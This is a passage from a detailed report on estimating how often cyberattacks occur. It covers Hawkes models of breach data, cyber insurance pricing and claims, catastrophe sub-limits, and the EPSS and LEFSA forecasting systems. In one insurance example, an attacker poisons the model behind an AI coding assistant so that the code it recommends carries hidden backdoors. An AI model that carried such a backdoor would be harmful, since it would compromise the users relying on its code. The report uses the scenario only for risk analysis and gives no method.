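which gives 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. If each event caused 0.9 more, the mean would be 20, and if it caused one or more there would be no stable mean at all, because the clusters would keep growing. A Poisson process with 4 events a month has the same yearly average of 48, but its standard deviation is about 7. In the Hawkes example it is about 13 if jumps fade by half in three weeks (β = 1 per month).

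In *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance*, Jang and Oh (2020) combine random outside shocks and self-excitation in one process and derive premiums from it, using numerical examples.

### Hawkes models of the breach data

In a 2019 talk, Boumezoued and colleagues presented a Hawkes process with two linked groups, theft or loss and hacking or malware, fitted to PRC breaches from 2010 to 2016. For hacking, the base rate was 0.12, and each breach raised the rate by 0.05, an increase that faded at a rate of 0.06. These values imply that time is in days. Each hacking breach would then directly cause about 0.8 more, spread over several weeks, and each theft or loss about 0.4 more, mostly within a day or so.

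Read literally, the fitted model implies that about four fifths of hacking breaches were consequences of earlier ones, which is hard to believe of breaches at unrelated organisations. A slow rise in hacking over the period would produce much the same fit, because the model has a constant base rate and can only account for busy months through earlier events. In the fitted model, hacking breaches also trigger thefts and losses, but not the reverse. A hack at one company is unlikely to cause another to lose laptops, so a shared cause such as publicity or reporting habits seems more likely.

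A later paper by the same researchers, *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020), found that a model in which each breach raises the rate of later breaches after a delay fits the PRC data better than one in which the rate jumps immediately. The delay could reflect how attacks spread, or how long victims take to announce breaches, since the PRC dates breaches by when they became public.

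Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet addressed the problem of mistaken causes by adding one outside cause, the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. In their model, each disclosure temporarily raises the rate of attacks, as does each attack. They first tested the model on three days of simulated attacks in which each attack caused 0.71 more on average. Fitting their model gave an estimate of 0.69 for this figure, while fitting a model without disclosures gave 1.04, which would mean runaway growth.

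They then turned to Hackmageddon, because the PRC list does not say which software flaw a hacker used, and fitted the model to the attacks of 2021. For disclosures they tried several lists, including the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and its much larger National Vulnerability Database. Their estimates divide the long-run average of about seven attacks a day as follows:

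| Model | Base rate | Caused by disclosures | Caused by earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosures | 2.7 | | 4.2 |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | 2.7 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| National Vulnerability Database | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With the largest list, the number of attacks that each attack causes drops from 0.61 to 0.36. Much of the apparent contagion may therefore have had an outside cause, and other causes missing from the model could reduce the figure further. The total of 2.0 attacks a day is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the effect of a single disclosure puts it anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.7. The National Vulnerability Database also adds nearly 50 serious flaws a day, so its effect is close to a steady background. If both databases add fewer entries at weekends, the working week alone could explain the link between them.

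The model fits modestly better than an ordinary Hawkes process. The squared error in the predicted number of attacks, as a share of all attacks, falls from 1.04% to 0.84%. Neither the talk nor the 2023 paper reports how much better the Hawkes models fit than a Poisson process on the same data. Hillairet (2026) has since extended the model so that disclosures can also come in clusters.

### Predicting the following year

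A model can fit past clusters and still fail to predict new ones, so the useful test is on held-back data. In their 2019 talk, Boumezoued and colleagues used data up to 2016 to predict 2017. The forecasts were good for hacking and for each sector, but poor for theft and loss, because the model had no downward trend. The researchers suggest adding one by hand, which again requires deciding how a curve continues.

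For Hackmageddon, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet simulated the year after the 2021 data 10,000 times and compared the results with the 2,649 attacks recorded in 2022. They concluded that the models seem to capture the dynamics of the attacks. By a rough calculation, a constant Poisson process at the 2021 rate would give between 2,445 and 2,611 attacks in nine years out of ten, which is below the 2022 count. The ordinary Hawkes model has almost the same average but a wider range, about 2,320 to 2,740, which includes that count. Its advantage is that it allows for more variation, not that it predicted the increase. This helps an insurer decide how much money to hold in reserve but does little for a company that needs the average.

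The year 2022 was also an easy test, since it had the smallest rise in the series. If the researchers had fitted the same kind of model to 2018, with an average of 1,310 attacks a year and each attack causing 0.61 more, the forecast would have put the chance of more than about 1,460 attacks in 2019 at one in twenty. Hackmageddon recorded 1,788. Clustering around a constant base rate cannot explain growth of that size.

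### Clusters and attackers' decisions

Attacks can cluster without attackers choosing or adapting. Researchers also use Hawkes processes in geophysics and neurobiology, where nobody is making decisions. A computer worm that copies itself between machines produces clusters without any further choice by its author, and clusters appear in breach records if organizations tend to announce breaches on Fridays. Deliberate attacks can also occur without clustering. If thousands of criminals each pick their targets independently, their combined attacks approximate a Poisson process.

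*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending, in which a company pays to lower the probability that an attack succeeds. It makes attacks arrive as a Hawkes process, so each attack raises the rate of later ones. The company can then spend more after a burst of attacks, and in the paper's simulations this works better than a plan based on Poisson arrivals. But spending only affects whether attacks succeed, not how many arrive, and a failed attack raises the rate of later attacks as much as a successful one. In FAIR's terms, the threat event frequency depends on past attacks but not on susceptibility. Criminals who gave up on a well-defended company or returned to a weak one would violate this assumption.

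In the 2023 model by Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, defenders can reduce the number of attacks in a second phase, which starts when an insurer and its clients respond to an outbreak. From then on, new disclosures have no effect, and the base rate and the influence of earlier attacks can both be lower. In one scenario, the response starts on the third day and the insurer can help five clients a day. Cutting the base rate by about a third keeps the expected number of new attacks within that capacity for the rest of a ten-day outbreak. The size of the cut is assumed, because the researchers did not fit the second phase to data. Companies respond in different ways, and the records contained too little information even for Log4j, a flaw in widely used software that accounts for 30 Hackmageddon entries. Fourteen of those entries list the victims only as "multiple organizations" and do not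 show whether attackers came back after the victims patched the flaw.

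## Insurance prices, claims and contract limits

Insurers know how many companies their records cover, which people who compile breach lists do not, and they lose money when they badly misjudge how often losses occur. A company that wants to know how often attackers succeed against similar firms could therefore look at insurers' prices and claim payments.

### How US insurers compute a premium

US state laws forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers in a state's regulated, or admitted, market therefore have to submit rate filings, which show the regulator what a policy covers and how they compute the premium. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 69 contained a distinct pricing schedule. Nineteen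 schedules set a flat price, and 50 adjusted a base price for each customer.

Insurers charge a flat price mainly to small businesses, and it doesn't vary between customers except by a broad hazard group in four of the 19 schedules. They calculate it as the National Bureau of Standards' annual loss expectancy, which is attack frequency multiplied by cost, plus a margin. In one filing, which Romanosky and colleagues show in slides about the study, the insurer puts the frequency of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and its cost at $49,800, so the expected loss is $99.60 per customer. The insurer keeps 35% of the premium as its margin, so the premium is $99.60 / 0.65, or about $153.

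An insurer needs a source for an attack rate like 0.20%, or one attack a year for every 500 customers. One company told its regulator that it took its rates from two surveys in which businesses reported computer crimes against them, so its premium could be no more reliable than the survey answers.

Schedules with a base price look more precise. One in the slides lists a base price of $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets and $45,000 for one with up to $100 billion. An accounting firm pays 0.85 times the base price, and a healthcare company pays 1.20 times. In 39 of the 50 schedules, the premium also depends on the customer's security. One Californian insurer multiplies the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the customer has a security policy and reviews it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it does neither, so a reviewed policy can reduce the premium by up to a third.

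Insurers probably had no evidence for such discounts. In a later talk, *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) said that insurers do not know which controls reduce risk the most, and suggested that they compare applicants' answers with their later claims. The application forms covered 118 topics. They had detailed questions about the kind and amount of data a company held but rarely any about its computers, and only one had a question about its security budget. Almost all had questions about past incidents. In FAIR's terms, the answers help estimate the size of a loss and, to a small extent, susceptibility, but give hardly any information about how often criminals will attempt an attack.

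Romanosky and colleagues also found 56 filings in which the insurer explained its prices to the regulator. Many insurers admitted that they had no reliable record of losses. One had received no claims in three years. Another used the loss trend from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because the two products had similar limits. Some relied on the judgement of their underwriters, the staff who decide whom to cover and at what price, and several started from their competitors' prices. Insurance professionals told the researchers that starting from competitors' prices is common and appropriate. It makes commercial sense, but similar prices across insurers are then weak evidence that any of them is right.

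### Working back from premiums to losses

Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried to recover insurers' beliefs about losses from their prices. They used 26 Californian filings from 2008 to 2018. One of these has a base price of $5,225 for a company with revenue of $50 million to $100 million. A retailer in that band that wants $1 million of cover (the limit) and agrees to pay the first $25,000 of any loss itself (the deductible) would pay

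$5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = $4,964

where 0.95 is the factor for the deductible, and the two ones are the factors for the limit and the retailer's hazard class.

Many combinations of frequency and cost fit a single premium. A 1% chance of a payout of $496,400 and a 10% chance of a payout of $49,640 both have an expected value of $4,964. Woods and colleagues narrow the possibilities by comparing premiums for different limits and deductibles. They assume that the premium equals the expected payout. For a deductible D and a limit L, that gives

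premium = ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for x from D to D + L

because the insurer pays each dollar between D and D + L only if the loss is large enough to reach it.

In the same filing, a $2 million limit has a factor of 1.132, so the second million of cover adds 0.132 × $4,964, or $655, to the premium. If that is also the expected payout on the second million, the chance of a loss reaching that layer is about $655 / $1,000,000, or 0.066% a year. Raising the deductible from $50,000 to $100,000 lowers the premium by $366, which implies a chance of a little under 1% that a loss reaches that range.

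Each filing offers many such combinations, and the 26 filings give 6,828 premiums for a hypothetical retailer with revenue of $50 million. For each insurer, Woods and colleagues used a computer to search six families of loss distribution for the curve that best reproduced the premiums. They then averaged the 26 best curves, following Francis Galton, who averaged fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight.

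The average curve gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, or about once in 44 years. The chance of any loss over $50,000 is 4.7%. The expected loss is $428,000 a year, but this figure is much less reliable because 54% of it comes from losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, which a retailer with revenue of $50 million could hardly suffer. Those losses come from a single curve, fitted to a filing that offered no more than $5 million of cover. By a rough calculation from the published probabilities, losses of up to $10 million contribute only about $30,000 of the expected loss.

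The 2.3% depends less on such extrapolation, since most of the insurers sold at least $10 million of cover. But it is inferred from their prices on the assumption that they made no profit and had no expenses. If they expected to pay out only half of their premiums in claims, the implied chance would halve to a little over 1%.

### What else goes into a premium

Woods and colleagues acknowledge that insurers may deliberately charge too little, either to collect claims data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. Competition can also push prices below expected losses across the whole market. Galton's method of combining many guesses works best when people guess independently, but the filings contain prices that insurers took from one another.

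Filed prices may also differ from what customers pay. Many filings let underwriters adjust the price for a customer's security at their discretion, often by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Admitted insurers received only 25% of premiums in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The rest went to insurers outside the admitted market, which do not have to file their prices in the same way.

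Insurers also revised their filings much more slowly than attackers change their methods. Only three in the sample filed new prices for the same cover, and one of them cut its price by over 40% after nine years.

The filings also imply that all kinds of cyber loss have the same distribution of sizes. Insurers usually priced extra cover as a fixed fraction of the price of liability cover, whatever the limit or deductible. In the 14 filings that offered ransomware cover, its base price averaged $843, compared with $7,211 for liability. Read literally, this means that ransomware losses are rarer than lawsuits but vary in size in the same way, which Woods and colleagues say seems intuitively wrong. The last of their filings dates from December 2018, shortly before a surge in ransomware gave insurers a reason to reconsider this pricing.

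### The ransomware surge

Insurers had little experience of ransomware on which to base prices. Almost half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues read excluded extortion and ransom claims, and only about a third covered them. According to *Cyber Insurance*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the share of one large broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. As attacks became more frequent and severe, insurers reduced coverage limits in some sectors, such as healthcare and education. More than half of surveyed brokers' clients saw prices rise by 10% to 30% in late 2020.

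The larger increases came in the next two years. The table uses NAIC's figures for insurers based in the US, and the last column shows premiums divided by the number of policies.

| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.77 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.80 billion | 3.75 million | $1,280 |
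| 2022 | $7.24 billion | 3.91 million | $1,850 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

The average premium was 2.7 times as high in 2022 as in 2020. This average combines small additions to other policies with large stand-alone policies, so it shows the direction of prices better than their level. Insurers who had based ransomware prices on claims from the 2010s later judged that they had charged too little for the claims that followed.

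Attack frequency was only one cause of the increase, because each claim could also cost more. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, also influenced prices, since they took on 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022. Insurers also began to require controls such as multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, and backups that intruders cannot reach. Questions about two-factor login had been uncommon in the earlier filings. The number of policies fell by 7% in 2021, so the insured companies were not quite the same group after the surge as before.

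The loss ratio, which is claims cost divided by premiums, rose above 50% during the surge, then stayed at or below that level until 2025, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best. Higher premiums could lower the ratio without any decline in attacks. If claims per policy had stayed the same from 2020 to 2022, the rise in premiums alone would have cut a loss ratio of 70% to 26%. Better security among customers and police action against ransomware groups may also have contributed, but the loss ratio does not show how much each factor mattered.

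Premiums based on past claims were too low before the surge, which then seems to have pushed them higher than later claims required. According to figures from the broker Howden, cited by NAIC, global prices were 22% below their mid-2022 peak, while claims and expenses together averaged only about 70% of premiums.

### From claims to a rate

The NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims in 2024 on 4.37 million policies, or about 1.1 claims per 100 policies. Claims rose by almost 40% that year while the number of policies did not change, so the claim rate rose by the same amount.

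The claim rate depends heavily on what counts as an event. Insurers closed 9,941 claims with a payment in 2024 and 28,555 without one. They paid on about 0.5% of primary policies, which are a company's main cyber cover, and on about 0.02% of the small cyber additions to other policies. A company that took the market-wide figure as its own rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Claims also include accidents, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted businesses around the world in July 2024. A customer could claim for that interruption although nobody had attacked it.

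An insurer that pays only for losses above the deductible will also miss smaller attacks. If its customers choose higher deductibles when premiums rise, claims per policy will fall even if attacks are as frequent as before. When premiums fall, customers may choose lower deductibles, and claims can rise without any increase in attacks. NAIC reports that many companies sought lower deductibles as the market softened in 2024, so part of any rise in claims during that period could come from the change in deductibles.

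### Premiums and claims in 2026

US premiums fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, according to AM Best figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026). The loss ratio rose for the second year running in 2025, to 53%.

Analysts disagree about how much the US cyber insurance market grew. AM Best counted $7.5 billion of premiums in 2025, up from $7.1 billion. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of that gain to one insurer, which moved a block of business from an offshore entity to the US. Fitch, another rating agency, reported growth of nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

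Insurers' claims rose while their prices fell. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from a US cyber insurer, describes record highs in both the frequency and the average cost of claims in 2025. The frequency of ransomware claims was high but stable, while their cost rose. At Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer, the average claim from a company with revenue of at least $1 billion doubled in a year, from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Chubb attributes the increase partly to rising costs of business interruption and litigation, which have little to do with how often attackers try.

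Competition probably explains much of the fall in premiums. Guidewire, which sells software to insurers, reports in *Underwriters Facing Constant Recalibration in the Cyber Risk Space Could Turn Challenge* that the number of cyber insurers in the London market rose from 25 to 45 in five years. It also cites the broker Lockton's finding that premiums fell by an average of 11% in 2025 while cover became broader. The method of Woods and colleagues, applied to prices from 2024 and 2026, would probably suggest that losses had become rarer or smaller, even though insurers' own records showed more claims and more expensive ones.

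*Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) summarises several reports in which the credit-rating agency Moody's warns that attackers are getting faster. AI has so far strengthened existing techniques such as phishing and deepfakes, and attackers can now scan networks for flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so an attack that used to take weeks may take hours. Moody's sees early signs of autonomous attacks but does not expect fully autonomous, adaptive malware for another three to five years.

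If Moody's is right, the claims of 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to 2027. Faster scanning would raise contact frequency, in FAIR's terms, and less time to fix flaws would raise susceptibility. If each rose by half, losses would be 2.25 times as frequent. Insurers might cut premiums even if they agree with Moody's, since an insurer that raised its prices early would lose customers to competitors that had not. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best considers the market still profitable, and profits give insurers room to keep cutting prices.

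CyberCube, a firm that models cyber catastrophes, projects in *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* that US cyber insurance premiums will reach $45 billion by 2034 in its middle case. It assumes that changes in the threat will not fundamentally alter the frequency or severity of attacks, but concedes that innovations in AI could upset the projection.

### Losses that arrive together

Besides attacks on individual customers, an insurer has to prepare for accumulation, when a single event produces claims from many customers. CyberCube estimates that insurers held about $20 billion of capital to back $8 billion of US premiums in 2023, enough for a catastrophe they expected once in 250 years.

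Estimates like this come from simulation. *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats*, by the broker Gallagher, explains that actuaries simulate 10,000 or 50,000 years of catastrophes and take the average annual loss. They spread this loss over the policies, for example by adding the same amount to each premium. The simulation needs a frequency for every kind of catastrophe, including those that have never happened.

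Gen Re, a reinsurer, argued in August 2026 that no such frequency exists for the largest cyber and AI events. It used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known or can be estimated, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Gen Re illustrates the distinction with two urns, an example taken from Daniel Ellsberg. The first contains one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a ticket that pays $100 for drawing amber is worth $5. The second also contains 20 marbles, but nobody knows how many are amber, so the fair price of the same ticket could be anything from nothing to $100.

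Gen Re then imagines an insurer with 10,000 policies. Each customer pays $15,000 a year for a limit of $2 million, so annual premiums total $150 million. About 2% of customers have a contained incident each year, such as ransomware on one network. The insurer can expect 200 claims at $250,000 each, or $50 million, and can estimate the number and size of these claims from its own records.

Suppose that 4,000 of the customers write software with the same AI coding assistant, and that an attacker has poisoned the model behind it so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has ever recorded such an event. The insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay if the attacker used every backdoor at once, which is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, equal to 53 years of premiums.

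Gen Re's remedy is to set a lower limit (a sub-limit) in the contract for losses from a shared software supplier. With a sub-limit of $100,000 per policy, the same event costs at most 4,000 × $100,000, or $400 million. If the attack has a yearly probability p, the price of each of the 10,000 policies should include p times the total loss, divided by 10,000.

| Assumed chance per year | Addition to each premium, full limit | Addition to each premium, sub-limit |
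|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $800 | $40 |
| 1 in 250 | $3,200 | $160 |
| 1 in 50 | $16,000 | $800 |

Without the sub-limit, the addition ranges from a small surcharge to more than the entire $15,000 premium, depending on the assumed probability, which nobody can check. The sub-limit keeps the addition to about 5% even at the highest of the three guesses, so the insurer's uncertainty about the probability no longer matters much.

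The $400 million is about 267% of a year's premiums, and routine claims bring the total to 300%. Gen Re chose the figures with reinsurance in mind. Reinsurers often take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, and many of these contracts stop paying when losses reach about 300% of the premiums the reinsurer received. The industry's model policy wording also defines a widespread event by a count, such as five or more outside computer systems affected by an attack, so that neither side has to judge how likely the event was.

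The smaller cap depends on knowing which customers use which suppliers. If an insurer overlooks a shared supplier, the loss could extend to all 10,000 customers, and the sub-limit would then allow $1 billion in payouts, or 667% of premiums. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* adds that selling more policies to small and medium-sized businesses, which insurers see as an underserved market, could increase accumulation. Sub-limits in cyber policies also do not cap losses claimed under ordinary property or liability policies, the "silent" exposure in the subtitle of Recamara's article.

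Many analysts would reject Gen Re's claim that no probability attaches to the second urn. An expert using Hubbard and Seiersen's methods would give one anyway, as a measure of her own doubt, and could then price the ticket. Knight's distinction does not prevent this, but it still matters to the insurer because no record of such events supports her figure. The lack of a record hardly matters for a single $5 bet, but with a possible loss of $8 billion, an error in her figure could bankrupt the insurer before later claims could correct it. Gen Re also has an interest in the argument, because sub-limits reduce what a reinsurer pays.

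But Gen Re may be too confident about the first urn. Its example assumes a stable 2% frequency, yet the ransomware surge involved exactly this kind of contained incident. If the frequency rose to 4% and the average cost to $375,000, routine claims would consume the whole $150 million. The insurer would soon find out about such a change in ordinary attacks, unlike with the poisoned model.

### Attacks backed by states

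Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, requires stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks, in addition to any exclusion for war. Over half of the older US policies that Romanosky and colleagues examined already excluded claims related to war, terrorism or military action.

States can attack for strategic reasons unrelated to a victim's money, and a conflict may begin with little warning, so past claims are of little help in estimating how often such attacks will happen. An insurer that excludes them does not need an estimate, but it has to establish who was responsible for an attack. Lloyd's therefore requires exclusions to include a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state. That basis may be hard to apply when criminals and governments use similar tools, or when a government tolerates a criminal group without directing it.

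Under both exclusions and sub-limits, the customer bears the uninsured part of the loss. If the poisoned coding assistant cost a company $2 million, the company would pay $1.9 million of that itself under the sub-limit. It faces the same unknown probability as the insurer did, with less capital and less information about other victims.

### Repricing every year

Some in the industry think insurers can tolerate unstable frequencies because a policy usually lasts one year, so they only need an estimate for the next 12 months and can correct it at renewal. In one filing from the study by Romanosky and colleagues, the regulator told an insurer to review its claims every year and file new prices where appropriate. The insurer Coalition says in *Cyber Insurance Pricing Shouldn't Be a Secret* that it can adjust prices even before losses appear, because it scans the internet for signs of the next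 popular targets.

There is much truth in this for routine attacks. In Gen Re's example, claims take a third of the premium. If expenses take another 30%, the insurer avoids a loss as long as claims cost no more than 2.1 times what it expected. The frequency could double in a year without causing a loss, and the insurer could then raise its premiums. Something like this happened after 2020, and the market survived.

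The margin is thinner now. With 2025's loss ratio of 53% and the same expenses, the profit would disappear if claims costs rose by about a third. The number of US claims rose by more than a third in 2024, although the average claim may have been smaller.

Repricing also depends on finding out about losses quickly. Lawsuits after a data breach can take years to settle, and AM Best sees claims shifting towards them. An insurer that sets its premiums for 2027 will not know what the breaches of 2025 cost in total. Even an insurer with good information may be unable to raise its premiums, because customers can leave for a cheaper competitor. Coalition's scans might well detect a new threat early, but premiums have fallen across the market while claims have risen.

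Insurers could tolerate the ransomware surge partly because they passed its cost on to customers, through premiums that nearly tripled in two years and lower limits for hospitals and schools. After an event like the poisoned coding assistant, raising prices would come too late to protect the insurer, because an uncapped loss would take decades of premiums to recover. Insurers therefore use yearly pricing for routine claims and contract limits for the rest.

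A single company can't easily copy the first method. An insurer with 10,000 customers and an expected 200 claims a year would rarely see more than about 230 by chance, so it would notice a doubling of the frequency within months. If attacks on the payroll company became twice as frequent, its chance of a year without a loss would fall only from 82% to 67%. The company could revise its estimate every year without having any new evidence.

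## Forecasts from security monitoring data

A single company learns little about its risk from a year without a breach, but it may own thousands of computers, each monitored by security software that keeps records. Some researchers therefore forecast smaller events over shorter periods, such as whether a given computer will have a security incident next week, or whether anyone will attack a given software flaw in the next 30 days. They find out within weeks how accurate the forecasts were and can refit their models to the new data.

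### Incidents on individual machines

Mnemonic, a Norwegian security company, monitors its clients' computers for attacks. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* describes a forecasting system built with that data, called LEFSA (Loss Event Frequency Security Analyser). The data covered 110,924 machines in 23 organisations over 12 weeks. Not every machine was active every week, which left 952,770 machine-weeks. Mnemonic's analysts reported an incident in 0.134% of them, or about 1,280.

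LEFSA summarises each machine's week as counts covering its exposure to attack, software flaws, security controls and threats, along with whether it had an incident. It then estimates the probability of an incident in the following week using XGBoost, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on all the weeks so far, tested its forecasts on the next week, added that week to the training data and repeated the process. One model for all 23 organisations generally did better than a separate model for each.

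These incidents are much more common than the losses in a FAIR analysis. The 1,280 cases in 12 weeks amount to about 240 a year for each organisation, while the payroll company expected 0.2 losses a year. Some of the incidents may not have been real compromises, and the analysts may have missed others. To get a loss event frequency from LEFSA's forecasts, a company would still have to estimate how many incidents cause harm.

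### How to judge forecasts of rare events

LEFSA was right about 99.87% of machines in an average week, but incidents are so rare that forecasting "no incident" for every machine would have been right about as often. Accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of the model's skill, and the researchers also report measures that depend on how well it ranks the machines.

The best known measure is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A security team using the forecasts must pick a threshold and inspect every machine above it. A lower threshold catches more incidents but also flags more healthy machines. The curve plots the share of incidents caught against the share of healthy machines flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine with an incident has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen machine without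 one. LEFSA's mean was 0.90, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Even a forecast that scores 0.90 can produce many false alarms. At that score, a threshold could catch 80% of incidents while wrongly flagging 15% of healthy machines. Among 100,000 machines with 134 incidents, that threshold would catch 107 incidents and raise about 15,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged machine in 140 would have an incident.

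Precision-recall AUC exposes this problem. Precision is the share of flagged machines that have an incident, and recall is the share of incidents the team catches. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking's score equals the share of machines with incidents. LEFSA's mean of 0.23 is far better, but it still implies that most flagged machines were false alarms.

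| Measure | LEFSA, mean | LEFSA, weekly range | Same forecast for every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.87% | 99.75% to 99.95% | 99.73% to 99.94% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall AUC | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.094% | 0.023% to 0.187% | 0% to about 0.14% |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.30 | |

The last two measures concern the probabilities themselves. Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting forecasts into groups and averaging the gaps between each group's mean forecast and the share of its machines that had an incident. LEFSA's error was 0.094 percentage points, while the average machine had only a 0.134% chance of an incident. Forecasting 0.134% for every machine would have produced errors of a similar size, as the last column shows. The calibration slope is more informative. A slope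 of 1 means that the forecasts are spread out correctly, a lower slope that they are too extreme, and a higher one that they are too cautious. LEFSA's slope averaged exactly 1.00, but single weeks were off by up to 30% in either direction.

### Why a weekly forecast does not give a yearly rate

An incident in the current week was the strongest predictor of an incident in the next. This is useful to a security team, but it means that LEFSA's ranking depends heavily on which machines are already having incidents. The recurrence also rules out a simple Poisson model. If weeks were independent, a machine with a 0.134% weekly chance of an incident would have a 7% chance of at least one in a year. Because incidents recur on the same machines, fewer machines have any incidents than that model predicts, and those that do have more of them.

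Incidents also cluster across machines. About 106 machines were affected in an average week. If the machines were independent, the weekly total would have a standard deviation of about 10. Even after allowing for LEFSA's forecasts, the researchers measured a variance 37 times as large as independence implies, which would raise the standard deviation to about 63. Some shared cause missing from the model must affect many machines at once. LEFSA's designers want to combine the machine forecasts into forecasts for a business process or a whole organisation, but they left modelling these dependencies to future work.

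### Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts attacks by software flaw rather than by machine. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, publishes the scores for free. Companies want to rank flaws this way because they fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month.

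*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version of EPSS, which predicted whether a flaw would be exploited within 12 months of its disclosure. Users found this impractical because they plan patches month by month, so the second version switched to 30 days.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* how they trained the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Four organisations with sensors around the world supplied 6.4 million records of attacks between July 2016 and December 2022, which exploited 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws (6.4%). The researchers used XGBoost to relate the attacks to 1,477 characteristics of the flaws, such as the vendor, the type of flaw, its age and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. They tested the model on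 flaws as they stood on 1 December 2022 and attacks over the following 30 days. A company that fixed every flaw with a score of at least 36% would have fixed 3.5% of all flaws, including 67.8% of those exploited in the 30 days. Attackers exploited 78.5% of the flaws it would have fixed.

The developers released the current version, V5, in June 2026, and it scores more than 318,000 flaws. The table gives the developers' test results. The 2026 figures come from *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells services around it. The publication's description of the measure matches precision-recall AUC.

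| Ranking | Released | Score on December 2022 data | Score on May 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | | about 0.04 | about 0.025 |
| CVSS severity score | | 0.051 | |
| EPSS V1 | 2021 | 0.300 | |
| EPSS V2 | 2022 | 0.429 | |
| EPSS V3 | 2023 | 0.780 | |
| EPSS V4 | 2025 | | 0.514 |
| EPSS V5 | 2026 | | 0.633 |

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to fix, but it ranks flaws by technical severity and does hardly better than chance at predicting attacks. The developers have changed which attacks they count, and V4 added malware and detections on individual computers, so the two columns are not comparable and V5 is not necessarily worse than V3.

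Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call objectively very low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. But attackers exploited only about 4% of flaws that month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would score 0.04. EPSS's error is about 60% lower than that, which is good but less striking than the raw score.

Outsiders cannot easily check the scores. FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). *Ties at the Top* (2026) instead tests the scores against the US government's public list of exploited flaws, but that list records when officials added each flaw, which may be long after the attacks began.

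The sensors record any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the probability scores to get the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a device or in a whole enterprise. For a company with 100 unpatched flaws at 1% each, the result is 63%. That is the chance that someone will try to exploit at least one of those flaws somewhere, so the company still doesn't know whether attackers will target it, or how often.

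### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS does not use past attacks on a flaw as an input. When the developers tried it, the model gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, so it could no longer warn about new ones. The cost is that scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from NIST, proposed using a flaw's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it:

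LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

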